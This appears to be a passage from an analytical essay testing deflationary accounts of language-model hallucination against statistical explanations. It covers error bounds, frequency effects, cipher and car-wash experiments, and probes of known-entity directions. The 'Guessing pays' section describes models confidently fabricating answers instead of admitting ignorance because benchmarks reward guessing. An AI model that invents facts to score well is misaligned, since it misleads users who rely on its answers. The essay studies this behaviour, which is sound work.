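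Their explanation also depends on the claim that a transformer cannot abstain because it must always produce another token. But it can abstain by producing the tokens "I don't know." They themselves recommend trying training that rewards a model for deferring. If that worked on an ordinary transformer, the limit would come from the training rather than the architecture.

### Process and accuracy

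When Hicks, Humphries and Slater concede that likely text tends to be true text, they concede a great deal. Suppose that 70 per cent of the statements about some question in the training text give the right answer, that the other 30 per cent all give the same wrong one, and that a model has learned these proportions exactly. At temperature T, the probability that it outputs the right answer is

P(right) = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

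If 70 per cent of people answer a question correctly and the other 30 per cent all give the same wrong answer, a model that imitates them will be right 70 per cent of the time at a sampling temperature (T) of 1 and about 84 per cent of the time at T = 0.5. Its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as T approaches zero. So a system that only imitates people can be more accurate than they are. If only 30 per cent answered correctly, as with a popular misconception, a low temperature would push the model's accuracy towards zero.

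The bullshit account is compatible with any level of accuracy, because it concerns only how the text is generated. Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that the inaccuracies show that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it's right", but by their own reasoning the inaccuracies can't show this. A perfectly accurate model with the same design would be bullshitting just as much, so all the evidence that ChatGPT is bullshitting has to come from its design.

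A critic could say that this makes the account empty. Bender replies that nobody offered the description as a hypothesis, and she is partly right. "A novel is a sequence of letters, spaces and punctuation" is true of every novel, so the quality of *Middlemarch* doesn't refute it. But the description can't explain why some novels are dull, since the good ones are also sequences of letters. Descriptions can also be false. The parrot paper's description includes the claim that a language model has no model of its reader, which researchers have begun to check.

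The argument of principle is in a stronger position, because it is assessed by examining its premises and steps, much as mathematicians check a proof about triangles without measuring any. But if accurate answers can't count against the octopus argument, fabricated citations can't count in its favour. The claim "This isn't fixable" is a forecast about products, and an argument that doesn't depend on evidence about products can't support it alone.

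Bender and Koller made one prediction, that a system trained on form will eventually use language differently from a speaker who has grounding. They set no date, so no finite run of successes refutes it. The difference also doesn't have to be an error, since a scholar who never misremembered a page number would differ from other scholars by being more accurate.

Anyone who wants to test the account therefore has to add assumptions to it. Six predictions seem worth the trouble.

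### Where the errors should fall

If a language model outputs whatever is plausible given its training text, it should do well on facts that many people have written about and badly on facts that appear in that text once or never. Its wrong answers should also resemble correct ones. Hicks, Humphries and Slater cite a test in which ChatGPT supplied five references for its claims about biology. None of the titles existed, but each came with a number from the medical database PubMed that belonged to an unrelated paper.

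The account needs only one more assumption, that the model's probabilities roughly follow how often things appear in its training text. The account would be hard to defend if models made as many errors about famous facts as about obscure ones, or if their wrong answers were wildly implausible, like a birthday on 31 February. But the statistical account, which attributes errors to missing information and rewards for guessing, predicts the same pattern, so finding it isn't evidence either way about reference.

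Contact with the world should matter most where someone has to match words to a physical situation, such as a bear and some sticks, so a deflationist can predict that errors will cluster there. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect models to struggle with a story in which a man spills coffee on a remote control and then can't turn on the television. Their reason is that this chain of causes is less frequent in the training text, which attributes the errors to missing information rather than to a lack of contact. To predict something about grounding, a deflationist has to assume that text describes physical situations too poorly to make up for the lack of contact, even when people have written about them at length.

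A fair test would match two sets of questions for how often their subjects appear in text and how much reasoning they require. One set might ask whether a wet cardboard box will hold a stack of books, and the other which of two novels came out first. Models should make more errors on the first set if missing grounding matters, and do about equally well on both if only missing information matters. The questions also need clear answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close" and expect people to know at once which object was too close, but the candle and the cup are equally close to each other.

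The prediction that errors cluster around physical things is awkward for the missing-reference argument, because the most famous confabulations are citations and docket numbers, which are themselves text. A learner of form should have the least trouble with these. If the prediction were right, legal research ought to be one of the safer uses of a chatbot. Court filings with invented citations don't refute the prediction, because a particular citation is also a rare string, but they fit it poorly.

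### What should happen inside the model

Several deflationists hold that a language model does the same thing whether its output is true or invented. In Tech Policy Press, Bender and Inie wrote that these systems can't "make up" facts and don't make "mistakes". Their later guide to wording, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), recommends describing systems by what people build them to do or use them for. Their label "undesirable output" doesn't imply that the text was produced differently. Hicks, Humphries and Slater likewise deny that false output comes from a deviation in the usual process, and Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute success and failure to the same mechanism.

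The model does run the same calculation for every token, but that calculation can pass through different states. A machine that sorts letters also treats every envelope alike, yet when an address is smudged, its best match gets a low score, which an engineer can read. A deflationist who describes a model as choosing likely words already accepts that its states can differ, because some words are much likelier than others.

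The account predicts that nothing inside the model separates true output from invented output beyond how likely the words are. Hicks, Humphries and Slater come close to asserting this in Scientific American, where they see little reason to think that outputs connect to any internal representation. The prediction assumes that a system trained on form stores nothing like facts that it could retrieve in one case and lack in another. A measurement of the model's internal activity would count against the prediction if it distinguished recall from invention on subjects other than those the researchers used to set it up. The statistical account predicts such a difference, since a model that was trained on a fact many times should be in a different state from one that is filling a gap.

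Deflationists can object to a measurement of this kind. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that attempts to interpret AI systems rest on reification, or treating abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were concrete things. They may be right that researchers are too quick to call a pattern of numbers a representation. But the prediction was that there is no difference, and a statistical artefact that reliably separates true citations from invented ones is a difference, whether or not it is called a representation.

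A closely related prediction is that models can't tell what they don't know. If a model has no facts, only patterns of words, it has no way to notice that a fact is missing. Calibration alone is a poor test of this. In DeVilling's example, a model that attached 70 per cent confidence to every answer, and was right that often, was perfectly calibrated, but such confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. A better measure takes one right and one wrong answer at random and gives the chance that the right one has the higher confidence:

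A = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

with ties counting as half. The model in the example scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and a model whose confidence separated right from wrong perfectly would score 1. The prediction is that A stays near 0.5.

A model could also get a high score because it has learned to sound unsure about obscure computer scientists in general, since people hedge more when they write about obscure subjects. A better test would use a group of equally obscure people, with birthdays in the training text for only half of them, and check whether the model is more confident about that half. Researchers can look up which birthdays appear if they use a model like Olmo 3, whose training data are public.

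A deflationist can read the bridging premise in two ways, and the missing-reference argument yields this prediction on only one of them. If the premise means only that a system without reference can't grasp the difference between true and plausible sentences, nothing follows about the system's confidence. If it means that the system can't sort true sentences from plausible ones in practice, A should be near 0.5. The statistical account allows for a model that has a usable signal but guesses anyway because guessing earned it higher scores.

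A high value of A would also refute the claim that nothing inside the model separates truth from invention, because the confidence must have a source inside the model. A low value would not confirm the claim, because the model might contain a difference that doesn't affect its wording.

### What should fail to help, and what should work

Deflationists most often predict that confabulation will persist. DeLong (2026), in *Please*, holds that without a world model such systems "will always hallucinate", and that human feedback and careful prompting make superficial improvements without curing the tendency. Bender thinks better sources won't help either. She told getAbstract that a model's output would have no guarantee of accuracy even if developers used only sources that everyone considers reputable. In the lecture that The Student Life covered, she compared retrieval from good data to papier-mâché,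 which is still papier-mâché however good the paper. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that increasing scale won't solve the problem either.

The weak form of the prediction is that the rate of confabulation will never be zero. This is very likely true, since no body of text contains every fact, but it is also consistent with the statistical account, and people's rate isn't zero either. The prediction is also nearly untestable. If a model's true rate is p, the probability that n independent answers contain no confabulation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so even 3,000 answers without a confabulation would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

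The strong version of the prediction is that the rate of confabulation will stay high, or at least that more text, databases and further training won't reduce it by much. This assumes that all of these give the model only more form, and that more form can't make true statements more likely than plausible false ones. The station's announcement system, which a timetable database keeps accurate, gives reason to doubt the second assumption. A large and lasting fall in confabulation would count against the strong version, provided the model still gave the correct answers it gave before. Without that condition, a developer could get the same result by making the model refuse every question.

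Words like "polish" and "mask" make this harder to test, because they let a deflationist call any improvement superficial. They mean something only if the hidden confabulation would return under specified conditions. Ackermann and Emanuilov say it would return whenever a prompt goes beyond what the external aids cover, which suggests testing the improved model on subjects its developers did not have in mind. DeLong is less helpful here, since he expects inventions to come often and in ways we can't predict.

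The missing-reference argument doesn't by itself predict that grounding a model would reduce confabulation. It says that a lack of reference leads to fabrication, which doesn't imply that a system with reference would fabricate less. To use grounding as a direct test, a deflationist has to add that missing grounding is a main cause of confabulation and not one of several. Grounding in some things would also have to help with others, since a camera might teach a model a good deal about cups and candles but not the date of Adam Kalai's birthday.

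The word "grounding" can also mislead, because developers often use it to mean giving a model documents to draw on. Documents connect the model's words only to other words. Success with documents would therefore be evidence against the deflationary account's strong forecast about databases, but not evidence for the value of grounding in the sense of a connection to things outside language.

Grounding also adds information, since a photograph of a kitchen contains facts that a model may never have read. To separate the effects of grounding and information, researchers could train one model on text and photographs and another on the same text with detailed written descriptions in place of the photographs. If the model trained on photographs confabulated less, and not only about kitchens, contact with the world would seem to help beyond the information it provides. If the two models did equally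 well, the information would be enough to explain any improvement from the photographs. The statistical account predicts that they will do equally well, as long as the descriptions are as informative as the photographs.

In the table, the core argument is the seven-step argument from learning form alone to fluent falsehood, including its bridging premise.

| Prediction | Does the core argument entail it? | What it has to assume | What would count against it | Does the statistical account share it? |
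|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Errors follow textual frequency and plausibility | Yes, nearly | The model's probabilities roughly follow its text | As many errors about famous facts as about obscure ones, or wildly implausible answers | Yes |
| 2. Errors cluster where words must be matched to physical situations | No | Text describes such situations too poorly to replace contact with them | Equal error rates on physical and purely textual questions of matched frequency and difficulty | No |
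| 3. True and invented outputs do not differ inside the model | No | Training on form stores nothing that a model could retrieve or lack | An internal measurement that separates them on new subjects | No |
| 4. Models cannot tell what they do not know | Only if the bridging premise is about performance | Noticing a gap requires a grasp of facts | Confidence that is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones | No |
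| 5. Confabulation persists through scale, databases and further training | Only in the weak form, that some always remains | These add only form, and form cannot favour truth | A large, lasting fall without a loss of correct answers | Only in the weak form |
| 6. Grounding reduces confabulation | No | Missing grounding is a main cause, and grounding in some things helps with others | Photographs help no more than equally informative text | Only where grounding adds information |

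The core argument doesn't entail most of the predictions that could distinguish missing reference from missing information. If one of these predictions fails, a deflationist can therefore give up the added assumption behind it and keep the argument. This would be hard to do for the prediction about physical situations, because someone who admitted that text describes the physical world well enough to replace contact with it would have little reason left to insist that form carries too little signal. Admitting that true and invented outputs differ inside a model would be much easier, since the octopus argument doesn't rule out such a difference. It would be a bigger concession for Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who have doubted in print that the outputs connect to any internal representation.

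## Do errors follow gaps in the text or lack of contact with the world?

Both camps expect language models to do worst on facts that seldom appear in text. Defenders of the statistical account can also estimate how often such errors should occur, because Adam Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala have proved a minimum error rate for models that learn from perfectly accurate text. The proof doesn't depend on whether a model's words refer. If missing reference or grounding adds errors that gaps in the text don't explain, those errors are most likely to appear in physical situations and in tasks where the correct answer is an improbable piece of text.

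### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A learner can use a rule to work out that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers together. But no rule determines whether, in their example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A learner that hasn't come across such a fact can only guess, and almost every guess will be false because far more combinations of people, lunches and days are possible than true.

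How often a model has to guess depends on how much its training text leaves out, and we can estimate that from the text itself. Suppose 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 logged sightings are of species that appear in her log only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her is then about 20 per cent. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. She could easily have missed a species she has seen only once, so a log full of such species suggests that she has missed many more. Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to facts. If half of the statements about people's lunches in a body of text appear exactly once, about half of the lunch statements in any further text will be new.

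A model that matches its training distribution well gives unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text, but it can't separate the true ones from the false ones, and most are false. The share of false statements among those it generates should therefore be at least about as large as the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data. The exact bound subtracts a term for poor calibration and two terms that are small for large bodies of text.

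Kalai and Vempala argue that most references should appear in the training text more than once, because authors list their papers on CVs and web pages and several indexes record them. If so, there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and the errors would have to come from something else, such as a model being too small to store every title.

### Judging and generating

Kalai and colleagues later generalised the result by comparing generation with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given output is valid. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones drawn at random from a set of plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects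 it. The bound is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model makes an error when it generates text, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those same statements in the training distribution.

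To see why, suppose the model wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 5 per cent of the model's output. Suppose it also wrongly rejects true statements that make up 15 per cent of the training distribution. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 per cent of its output will be statements it rejects. Few of these can be true, since there are only |V| true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Errors therefore make up about 20 per cent of the output. The model sorted only 10 per cent of the pile wrongly, the average of 5 and 15 per cent, because each half of the pile counts for half of the total.

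For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. With err_iiv = 0.10, |V|/|E| = 1/364 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.187. A model that misjudges one statement in ten will generate errors at least 18.7 per cent of the time. (If "I don't know" also counts as valid, there are two valid answers per person, and the figure falls to about 18.5.)

The bound leaves open how large err_iiv will be. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues answer this with the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full statement, which holds with 99 per cent probability, is

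err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The figure of 20 per cent assumes a very large N. With perfect calibration, the bound is only about 8 per cent for a million examples but about 19 per cent for a billion. The bound can't be much higher than the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and makes errors at almost exactly that rate.

### Why grounding doesn't escape the bound

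The proof treats a model as a probability distribution over possible outputs. It does not rely on next-word prediction or on any assumption about what the outputs mean. It therefore applies to any learner that fits a distribution to its experience, whether that learner has cameras and hands or has only read text. Seeing and touching things would give a learner more examples, so it would make fewer errors about whatever those examples covered. But it would do no better than a text-only learner on arbitrary facts that it had encountered once or never.

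A deflationist could object that the proof assumes the bullshit account's claim that the learner aims to match a distribution rather than tell the truth. That is partly right. A base model is well calibrated because its training rewards a good match, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model that never errs can't be calibrated in this sense. An example is a program that has a database of questions and answers and outputs "I don't know" for any question not listed. But the objection concerns the aim of training, which developers can change without changing what any word refers to.

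The theorem about birthdays also assumes, for simplicity, that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to rise when either of the first two assumptions is made more realistic. The third fits birthdays well but does not hold for most of science.

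Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid false output by being badly calibrated. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Suppose only one in a million of these is true and the model has no way to tell which. Almost anything new it generates will then be false, however well or badly calibrated it is. They prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, and that a model can't hallucinate without innovating, since all the training statements are true. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training text grows, so a large enough text might solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't weaken this way, so more data alone won't help a model that keeps producing new statements.

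This framework supports the deflationist less than it seems to. Both the framework and the deflationist's view imply that a model can't tell true sentences from plausible ones, but the framework builds in that inability by assuming that every statement outside the training text is equally likely to be true. No learner could do better with the same evidence. The framework also doesn't define truth by reference to the world. As Das and Srivastava explain, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, the facts are whatever Wikipedia contains.

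The assumption is also false for many subjects. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that it would make discovery almost impossible, because a new truth would be no more probable than any of the countless new falsehoods. They add a "frontier" of candidates that the training data make fairly likely but do not settle. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that generates them will make, on average, one discovery for every false statement.

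They then trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA sequences with particular effects. To count as a discovery, an output had to match a result published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A deflationist can still call these outputs merely plausible given the text, but then plausibility sometimes leads to truths that were not in the text. That makes the contrast between plausibility and truth weaker than the missing-reference argument needs.

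Some writers appeal to a more sweeping proof. It uses a diagonal argument, a technique from the theory of computation, to show that for some possible set of correct answers, every language model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and even strengthen the theorem, but deny that it explains any practical problem. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a chatbot that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but users might never notice.

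Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be, developers can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as they like. This is compatible with Das and Srivastava's result, since a model with enough data would rarely need to go beyond that data. The amount required might be impossibly large in practice, but the learner in the proof receives only strings of characters paired with acceptable replies, so a system can in principle become as reliable as anyone wants without grounding. Bender and Koller could answer that they exempted training on marked answers, but that exemption also covers much of chatbots' post-training.

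### Do rare facts really go wrong?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the effect of the singleton rate by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film records that listed an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the share of records that appeared once rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about zero to about 50 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is below the singleton rate, which the bound allows because calibration also got worse.

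They then trained several small transformers on invented biographies and found the same tendency. In one of these, T5-Small, repeating 5 per cent of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut false output by about 40 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Repetition gives a model no new information and no contact with the people in the biographies, who don't exist. It makes the model overconfident about the repeated examples, so that it generates those more often and doubtful statements less often. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false output, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent.

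Larger models also make more errors about less well-known facts. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. They calculated each paper's error rate as the share of names on the real or generated author list that did not appear on both. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98 per cent in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was about 36 per cent in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 per cent in Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of an error by roughly a third.

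The wrong names were also plausible. Chinese names made up 16.2 per cent of the real authors and 17.3 per cent of the invented ones. The models gave an average of 2.5 names for papers with a single author, of which 2.3 were false, as one would expect from a model that had learned how many authors papers usually have. Both accounts predict errors of this kind. The models had no option to abstain, so the figures show how often they are wrong when they have to answer, not how often a chatbot that could decline would give a false name.

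The same study casts doubt on Kalai and Vempala's guess about references. Zhong and colleagues searched two open training corpora for the papers' titles and first authors, and almost never found those with fewer than five citations. The search undercounts because it misses entries with different punctuation or capitals. But 37 per cent of the 1.92 million papers in their full collection had at most two citations. If many papers appear in the training text at most once, rarity may explain invented references after all.

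Rarity doesn't fully explain the errors, however. GPT-4o did much better when it had to choose the right author list from four. Even on the least cited papers, it scored 79 per cent after correction for lucky guesses. It did less well when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author, but still far better than chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model often has some record of the authors that it fails to retrieve. This is a problem for the view that models invent facts only when the facts are missing. It is also a problem for deflationists, because a model with a partial record of who wrote a paper can draw on more than the usual form of author lists.

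Simple word counts are a poor guide to what a model has learned. In one test with the open model RedPajama-INCITE-7B, a classifier that used the model's own probabilities predicted about 77 per cent of its right and wrong answers to trivia questions. Adding counts of how often the wording occurred in the training text raised this to only about 78 per cent, according to *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025). Many of the longer word sequences didn't appear in the training text at all. The training text can state the same fact in many different wordings, so counting one wording doesn't show how often the fact appears.

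Comparing rare things with things that don't exist bears more directly on the question of reference. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on made-up concepts and reports that they behave very much as they do with rare ones. People suffer from rare diseases but not from made-up ones, so only the names of the rare ones have anything to refer to. If the models respond to both in the same way, it is probably because they have read little or nothing about either.

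### Guessing pays

A model that lacks a fact could still output "I don't know". The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is that chatbots so often answer instead because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate such an answer below a passable one that contained falsehoods.

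Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it has to be. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the random guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average. The published version in *Nature*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), puts this half of the argument in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

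The reasoning about the incentives scores create is sound, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from the tests its developers want it to pass. DeVilling traced a similar pressure to the preferences of human raters. Either incentive would work the same way on a student whose words plainly refer.

The blogger Scott Alexander builds on the comparison with students in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions but never wrote "Thomas Edison" for every inventor he couldn't name, though it would occasionally have earned him a point. He imagines a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin and writes an essay in which Edison invents it in 1910 to make cheaper gin out of cotton, citing a historian called John Smith. Embarrassment usually stops people from doing this, he argues, but models feel none and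 were rewarded for guessing during training. He is replying to people who treat fabrication as a bizarre, inhuman failure that shows models are blind pattern-matchers.

Pretraining heavily penalizes a model that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong date, contrary to Alexander's claim that training doesn't punish wrong guesses. When a birthday is unknown, the model does best by spreading its probability over the whole year. This becomes a guess only when the program draws one date and prints it. Alexander's description fits post-training better, at least where developers reward right answers and score wrong ones the same as no answer.

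### When likely text wins

A deflationist needs cases in which a model has all the necessary information but gives a more probable answer instead of the correct one. The best evidence comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting and reversing word order.

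GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places appears on the internet over 100 times as often as one that shifts it by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher, but when the same sentence was in the rare cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

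This closely matches what step 5 of the missing-reference argument describes, since the model drifted towards a fluent sentence with a similar shape. But the prompt fully determined the answer, so missing facts can't explain the error, and neither can missing reference, because a cipher is entirely form. Someone who knew no English could decode it letter by letter without a mistake, and might be less tempted by a sensible-looking sentence than an English speaker would be. Human proofreaders similarly overlook misprints because they see the word they expect. If language models were good at form and bad only at what lies beyond it, they should have been good at ciphers.

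McCoy and colleagues attribute the effect to the training task. They also list "lack of embodiment" among the task's effects on models, but separately from sensitivity to probability. The statistical account can also accommodate errors from lack of embodiment, because Kalai and colleagues count poor models as a cause of error alongside missing facts. Their example is a model that uses only the last two words of its input. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and across matching sentences about men and women it will be wrong at least half the time. Giving the model more of the sentence would fix this, but no amount of training text would.

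The cipher results come from older models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason step by step, did much better than its predecessors on many of the same tasks, though it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. Step-by-step reasoning also improved letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 does it reliably by spelling the word out and checking each letter. Neither improvement required a camera or a body. Newer models may still have some preference for likely text, but training and extra reasoning have already reduced it a great deal.

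### Car washes and bears

In 2026, a question became well known in which someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answered that it was close enough to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. A deflationist can fairly say that nobody who had ever washed a car would make this mistake.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested four models on 500 everyday choices of this kind. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the model has to say whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. The study also tested the models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that fit both candidates, except for one decisive fact, and the model had to choose between the two names. Both sets of questions offered two options,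 and the models had no outside tools. The table compares the error rates, with a range for the scientist questions across settings with less and more reasoning.

| Model | Similar scientists | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5–3.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3–11.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2–23.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6–37.2% | 36.4% |

Each model did about as badly on the tractor questions as on the scientist questions. DeepSeek without extended reasoning, for example, got 36.4 per cent of the tractor questions wrong and 37.2 per cent of the scientist questions. A lack of contact with the world should cause far more errors about tractors than about scientists' biographies, which anyone would look up in writing. Whatever makes one model worse than another seems to affect both kinds of question.

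This is a rough version of the fair test, which would match the two sets for difficulty and for how often their subjects appear in text. The questions were also designed to mislead, so the rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Gemini helped to write the scientist questions and GPT the everyday ones, which may have favoured those models. Some everyday questions are about office procedure, such as whether to give payroll an original receipt or a copy. A person who has never towed a trailer might also fail the question about testing a trailer's brakes.

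The errors in both sets have a common explanation that doesn't involve contact with the world. A short distance strongly suggests walking, and this association outweighs the less obvious fact that the car has to come too. With less reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 699 of the scientist questions wrong, but in 61 per cent of these cases it gave both of the facts it needed when asked for them separately. So in those cases it could produce the facts but failed to use them. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so fame alone wasn't the cause. When the prompt included written profiles of both scientists, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight settings and to at most 3.4 per cent in the other two.

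People make similar mistakes about things they know well. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Errors may also depend on the order in which a model produces its text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the car-wash problem, argues that a prompt that asks for the conclusion first makes a model commit to an answer before generating the reasoning for it.

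The bear emergency in the octopus paper is a better case for the deflationist than the car wash. People who handle sticks learn without trying how they bend, split and snap, and much of this may never have been written down because everyone knows it. If models were much worse at improvising with sticks than at equally hard questions about books, that would support the prediction about physical situations, but it wouldn't show whether the models lacked contact itself or only information that contact happens to provide. Gemini chose correctly in over 96 per cent of the everyday situations, and stronger models have appeared since, which suggests that text supplies more of this information than Bender and Koller expected.

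Contact with the world would help much less with rare arbitrary facts. A colleague who has had lunch with Adam Kalai every week for years can point to him, recognise his voice and refer to him, but may not know his birthday. To find out, the colleague would have to ask him or look it up. To learn such facts, a learner with a body and a learner with only text both need to have come across the right words.

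## Does a model differ inside when it recalls and when it invents?

People who have never come across Adam Kalai's birthday can usually tell that they don't know it. Several deflationists hold that a language model produces all its output in the same way. If they are right, a remembered date should differ inside the model from an invented one only in how likely the words are, and the model should be unable to detect which dates it hasn't learned. Researchers can test both predictions in open models, where they can record and change any number the model computes as it runs.

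### Reading and altering a model

A model passes its text through a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. One number rarely means anything by itself, so researchers treat the whole list as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. They look for directions in that space that match something recognisable, such as whether a sentence is cheerful.

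A probe finds a direction from labelled examples. Suppose a researcher has the lists x for a few thousand true and false statements. The researcher fits weights w so that the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, then tries the same weights on new statements. The usual grade for a probe is its AUROC, which is the measure A applied to the probe's scores, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

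A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list by adding up a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any one token, nearly all the amounts a are zero. Researchers look up which texts make a direction active, and those texts often have something obvious in common.

A direction can carry information that the model never uses. A thermometer shows that a patient has a fever, but warming the thermometer doesn't make the patient ill. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers use steering. They add some amount α of the direction d to the list while the model is running,

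x_new = x + αd

and watch whether the output changes.

### Names the model recognises

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions that mark whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 models complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. The labels are rough, since a model may guess correctly about a name it doesn't recognise.

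Using a sparse autoencoder, researchers found one direction that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. The "known" direction was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" direction was active on a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the "unknown" direction, which was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

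The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. With the "unknown" direction added, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model confabulate, as when it invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that the unaltered model had declined. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights cut refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added amounts were large, about twice the length of the original list, so the experiment is better evidence of what these directions can do than of how much they do in normal use.

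The sparse autoencoder had learned from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. So pretraining alone produced the difference between known and unknown names, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusals. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism, which involves attention heads, components that extract facts about a name and move them to where the answer begins. The "unknown" direction weakens their attention to the name. Recall and invention therefore differ inside the model, not only in how likely the final word is.

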